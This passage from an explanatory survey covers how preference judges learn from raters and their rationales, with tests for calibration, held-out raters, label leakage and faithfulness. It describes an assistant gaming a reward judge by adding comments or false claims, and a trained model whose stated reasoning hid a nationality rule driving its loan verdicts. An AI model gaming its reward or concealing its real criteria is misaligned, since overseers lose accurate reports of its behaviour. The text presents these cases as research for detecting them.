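To learn how a supplied rationale affects labels, a developer has to show it to some raters before they choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and responses like a medical treatment, and recommend targeted interventions because observational data have limits that more data won't remove. A rationale can be part of the treatment too, so the developer could randomly assign raters to read no rationale, "A is short" or "B is thorough", and record each rater's label.

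Among raters randomly assigned to read "A is short", the share who choose A is the quantity the developer wants. The developer needs to infer raters' value types only to predict the choices of a different mix of raters, or of one person whose earlier choices are known.

The closest experiments gave people suggested labels rather than reasons. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label quotations from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, and others saw no suggestions. People adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Those who saw suggestions also felt more confident, but they didn't work faster.

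The suggestions didn't seem to make people careless. About 12% of answers to simple comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. But the language models scored significantly higher when Schroeder and colleagues graded them against the assisted labels, which the models' own suggestions had influenced.

*The LLM Effect* (2024) reports a similar change among experts who labelled transcripts by topic. Their labels matched those of a language model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

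These results suggest that supplying a reason could move the share away from 0.74, but they cannot show how far, because a person can copy a suggested label without being given any argument for it. A reason could have more effect than a suggested label if it points out something the rater missed, or less if she can see that it is weak.

The developer also has to decide whether the judge should predict labels from raters who have read the rationale. If users will see the rationale with the answer, the judge should predict their reaction to both. If the model wrote the rationale only for the judge, the judge should predict what users would choose without reading it.

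### Choosing the audience

The error is more serious when a developer uses the judge's predictions as a reward. Suppose an assistant in training can comment on the first pair before the judge compares two new, correct responses, one short and one long. The judge treats the assistant's comment as the rater's own.

| Comment that the assistant adds | Response that the assistant offers | Judge's prediction that raters prefer it | Real share |
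|---|---|---|---|
| "A, it is short" | The shorter one | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| "B, it is thorough" | The longer one | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Either response can look like a clear favourite, even the longer one, which most raters reject. Training makes high-reward responses more likely, so the assistant would learn to add the comment that makes the judge assume a sympathetic audience. This need not improve the answers, and it doesn't change who will read them.

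*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of problem using the example of a child choosing a career. She will accept the answer of whichever parent she asks first. Her mother would say banker and her father would say doctor. Bankers get rewards more easily, so she asks her mother. She appears to be learning what she ought to want, but she determined the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

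Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's own actions can change what it will learn on average. The same idea applies to the judge. When raters write their own reasons, the judge's estimated probability that a rater prizes brevity may go up or down, but its average stays at 0.44 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.26 × 0.23 ≈ 0.60. An assistant that always supplies "A, it is short" moves the estimate to 0.95 every time.

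The parallel isn't exact, because their learner discovers its goal while pursuing it, whereas a developer may train a judge once and then leave it unchanged. But if a fixed judge infers the rater's values from the text it reads, that text can still steer it. Whether an assistant would learn to exploit this in practice depends on whether it can write anything that the judge mistakes for the rater's words.

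Keeping the original mix of value types removes the reward for choosing an audience, but the assistant can still gain by persuading real raters. In the invented experiment, "A is short" adds five percentage points to A's share, and a false claim about B might add more. Even a judge that predicted the raters' reactions perfectly would reward the false claim.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a counterfactual method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on the world and not on the learner's actions. A developer could do something similar by scoring each response as raters would if the assistant had added no comment. In the brevity example, A would get its share of 0.74 whatever the assistant wrote about it.

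However, the judge then ignores useful comments, such as a correct warning that B contains the wrong date. A developer could have a separate checker test factual claims and pass the true ones to the judge as facts about the responses, not as evidence about the rater. The checker would have to look for errors in both responses, because an assistant seeking a high reward has no reason to point out its own errors.

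## Testing whether the model has learned the raters' preferences

A preference model can predict most labels correctly and still be wrong about how many raters disagree, which ones, or why. A developer can check for these errors in the following order.

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare predicted and observed rater shares | Predictions sit near 0 or 1 on pairs that divide raters |
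| 2. Hold out whole raters as well as items | Information about the rater helps only for raters in the training data |
| 3. Discount rationales that restate the label | The rationales lose most of their apparent value |
| 4. Swap in a rationale from a rater with other values | The prediction stays still, or moves differently from such raters' labels |
| 5. Change one feature of the input and read the stated reasons | The verdict changes, but the reasons don't mention that feature |

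### Comparing rater shares

In the brevity example, 74% of raters choose response A. Suppose one model predicts A with certainty and another gives it a probability of 0.74. Both favour A, so both match 74% of the labels. Their squared errors differ. If y is 1 for a rater who chose A and 0 for one who chose B, the average of (prediction − y)² is

always predicting 1: 0.74 × 0² + 0.26 × 1² = 0.26

predicting 0.74: 0.74 × 0.26² + 0.26 × 0.74² ≈ 0.19

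For a true share p and a prediction s, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (s − p)². The first term comes from the raters' disagreement, and a model without information about the individual rater can't reduce it. Two randomly chosen raters disagree about this pair 38% of the time, and the first term is half that rate, 0.19. A developer with two labels per item can therefore estimate the lowest average error such a model could reach.

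Checking individual pairs takes many more raters. The observed share has a typical error of 25 percentage points with three raters and 9 points with 25. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a suitable test set, with 25 raters for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. Scores from reward models and language-model judges correlated less with people's average ratings on the pairs that divided raters most. Part of that drop may be statistical, because contested pairs all have average ratings close to a tie, which leaves little variation to predict. Low variation can reduce a correlation without increasing the squared error.

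A judge's probabilities can improve without any change in its accuracy. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of a judge based on Gemma-2-9B using a single fitted number. Its agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.7%, but its squared error against the shares in a simulated population fell from 0.116 to 0.084. A Gemini model simulated the population by answering as ten random personas per pair. The paper's test on human labels had three raters per item and counted only the majority verdict, so it doesn't show whether the judges match human shares.

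Calibration alone is too weak a test. If half the pairs have a share of 0.9 and half have 0.5, a model that always predicts 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish contested pairs from clear ones. Halpern and colleagues' pairwise calibration error measures calibration for a set of scoring functions.

### Holding out raters and items

To find out whether a model has learned something general about values, a developer has to test it on people it has never seen.

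| Test records | What could explain a good score |
|---|---|
| Familiar raters, familiar items | Memory of the raters and of the items |
| Familiar raters, new items | Knowledge of these particular raters |
| New raters, familiar items | Memory of how other people labelled the items |
| New raters, new items | Patterns that hold for other people and other texts |

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) show how much results can depend on whether the test raters appeared in training. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict 2,614 people's individual ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. On new texts from familiar raters, adding age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions, and adding the rater's ID number improved them much more. On raters absent from training, both additions improved predictions negligibly at best, compared with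 using the text alone. The demographic details had mostly helped with raters whose combination of details was unique, so the model had used them to identify individual raters.

An unfamiliar ID number contains no information about the rater, so that part of the result was inevitable. A fairer test for a model that learns about new raters from their labels or reasons would give it a few of each new rater's records and have it predict the rest. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) keeps the test items fixed and varies how many judgements the model receives from each person. If the model is learning about the person, its error should fall as it receives more judgements.

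The model also has to beat a baseline that uses no information about the rater, because it could otherwise score well on new raters just by predicting what most people think. For familiar items, this baseline can be the average of other people's labels. New items have no such average, so *The shape of individual differences in judgment* predicts one from the items' features. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) puts each annotator in only one of the training, validation and test sets but lets the same posts appear in all three. This split tests the model on new raters, but the model could still memorize the posts.

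Some experiments cannot run this test at all. The four annotators in the work of Sarumi and colleagues all appeared in the training data.

### Discounting reasons that restate the label

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, developed a way to measure what a rationale contributes apart from label leakage:

1. Train a small model to predict the label from the rationale alone, and mark the words that influence it most. A small model cannot follow an argument, so these words tend to be the ones that give the label away.
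2. Have another model rewrite the marked words to suit each possible label. "The answer is True" becomes "The answer is False", while the correct answer stays the same.
3. Train an evaluation model on the original and rewritten rationales together, with a penalty for relying on words whose link to the label differs between the versions.
4. On new questions with their original rationales, average log p(label | question, rationale) − log p(label | question). The second probability comes from a model that has no rationale.

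The table shows the results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse.

| Rationale | Example | Score without steps 1–3 | RORA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human facts | "People can ride horses," with other facts | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Human facts and the answer | The same facts, then "The answer is True" | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question restated as a claim | "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" | 0.505 | 0.043 |
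| Answer only | "The answer is True" | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Removing all doubt about an evenly balanced yes-or-no question scores log 2, or about 0.69. Without the correction, the answer alone scores almost that much. With the correction, the human facts score about three times as much as the answer alone, and adding the answer to them barely changes the score.

The correction is less complete on multiple-choice questions, where a restated question still scored 0.325, a quarter of the 1.30 scored by human rationales. RORA's scores for individual rationales also correlated only modestly (0.36) with people's ratings of how much new information they added, although the correlation for an earlier measure was just 0.05. The method doesn't check whether a rationale is true.

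Jiang and colleagues tested their idea on question answering, but it should also suit preferences. The word that reveals the label will often be the letter of the chosen response. An evaluation model that discounts the letter in "A is short" can still check which response is short and infer the choice, but it has nothing to check if the rationale is "A is better".

A developer should apply the test to training rationales as well as the model's own. Sarumi and colleagues trained one of their explainers on prompts that included the annotator's label, so its rationales may leak the label.

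### Swapping in another rater's reason

In the brevity example, a rater who chose A and wrote "it is short" picks the shorter of two new, correct responses with probability 0.86. If she wrote "it is correct", the probability is 0.42. A model that ignores reasons would predict 0.68 in both cases.

To test a model, a developer can replace the first reason with the second and leave the label and the new pair unchanged. The prediction should fall by 0.44. In real data, nobody knows in advance how far it should fall, so the developer must measure this from the later labels of raters who wrote each kind of reason. The comparison needs many raters because one person's next label is only a 0 or a 1.

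Two further swaps help to interpret the result:

- A paraphrase of the rater's own reason should leave the prediction about where it was. If the prediction moves, the model may be responding to writing style.
- If the prompt credits "it is short" to the model that wrote A, and the rater chose without reading it, the prediction should return to 0.68. If it stays at 0.86, the model is treating anyone's words as evidence about the rater.

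### Checking what drives the verdict

*Do models say what they learn?* tests whether a model's stated reasons reveal what drives its verdicts. The researchers knew the model's real criterion because they had trained it to use that criterion. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B invented loan applications and asked for its reasoning, then a recommendation. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, and for using the right format, but not for giving any particular reasons.

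The trained model followed the nationality rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but never gave nationality as a factor. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses (42.8% before training), usually while summarising the application. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it called the same $1,090 shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

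The researchers then took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality, kept the old reasoning and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The recommendation therefore depended mostly on the written reasoning, but nationality had determined what that reasoning said. A developer who only tested whether the recommendation follows from the reasoning would have missed nationality's influence.

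The developer should change a feature of the input and have the preference judge generate a new rationale and verdict. For example, the developer could pad response A with words that add nothing. If the verdict switches to B and the new rationale gives accuracy as the reason, the added length changed the verdict and the rationale omitted it.

The loan experiments are preliminary and use one small chat model, which may have learned to avoid citing nationality before the experiment began. The team also tried less sensitive criteria, such as age, occupation and education. The model still rarely cited them, although it often cited net income when that was the criterion. Another language model decided whether each response had used the criterion, and the team warns that what counts as using it is hard to define. All the rules were simple enough to follow without written reasoning, so a judge that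 has to work through a complicated comparison may reveal more about its criteria.

### Scoring reasons when several are valid

Developers can also compare a model's reasons with human ones, as the rationale-consistency measure does. They usually choose one reference answer, called the gold rationale. In the brevity example, the most common answer is "A, it is short", which 44% of raters give. If that is the gold rationale, a model that always writes it scores 100%. A model that gives each of the three answers as often as the raters do scores 44%, because the test counts the other 56% of its answers as errors.

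*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to combine annotators' rationales, using hate-speech datasets in which annotators highlighted the words behind their labels. A majority vote keeps only the words that at least half the annotators highlighted, a union keeps every word that anyone highlighted, and a soft rationale weights each word by how many annotators highlighted it.

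The team trained two kinds of model, MRP and SRA, on different versions of the labels and highlights. The table gives results for English posts with three annotators each. The overlap score treats each word as either highlighted or not, while the ranking score uses the importance the model gives each word.

| Model and training data | Overlap score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| MRP, majority | 0.141 | 0.745 |
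| MRP, soft | 0.498 | 0.435 |
| SRA, majority | 0.539 | 0.753 |
| SRA, soft | 0.530 | 0.798 |

The overlap score favours soft training for MRP, and the ranking score favours majority training. Across the models tested on this dataset, the correlation between the two scores was 0.01, so a developer could reverse the conclusion about a model by changing the measure.

The evidence is mixed for Muscato and colleagues' conclusion that softer training data generally give better results. On Portuguese comments, SRA trained on majority data beat SRA trained on soft data on both scores, 0.716 to 0.429 and 0.831 to 0.814. One of the paper's examples shows why labels and reasons need separate tests. Two annotators called a post hate speech and a third called it merely offensive. A soft model highlighted words from all three annotators' selections, including "idiot", which only the third had chosen,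 but it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 when only one of the three had used that label.

Even people who judge finished rationales can disagree. Five judges rated how plausible the model's highlights were for a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, and their scores ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5.

Without a standard, poor reasons pass. A model could highlight every word, or list every reason anyone might have, and so include all the valid ones. The dataset that Sarumi and colleagues use suggests a better standard. Four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels, and each annotator then judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. Several explanations can pass this test, even for opposite labels, and a careless one can fail. Sarumi and colleagues compare each reason generated for an annotator with the one that annotator gave, so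 a minority reason counts as correct for the person who holds it.

Some standards may also be common to most raters. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) had language models and three of the authors score step-by-step answers on twelve attributes. They then trained a model to predict from these scores which answers people had preferred. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors throughout. On one benchmark, conciseness counted in an answer's favour when Gemini supplied the scores and against it when GPT-4o did. The human preferences were the same in both cases, so the reversal comes from how the two models scored conciseness rather than from disagreement among raters. The questions were about mathematics and logic, where correctness matters more than it would in a choice between two poems.

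For preferences, a developer could first reject reasons that make false claims or don't support the label, then compare the mix of remaining reasons with the mix the raters gave. A model that always writes "A, it is short" would pass the first step but fail the comparison, because it never gives the other raters' reasons. A model that explains every choice of A by its friendlier tone would also fail the comparison, even if A really is friendlier, because no rater gave that reason.
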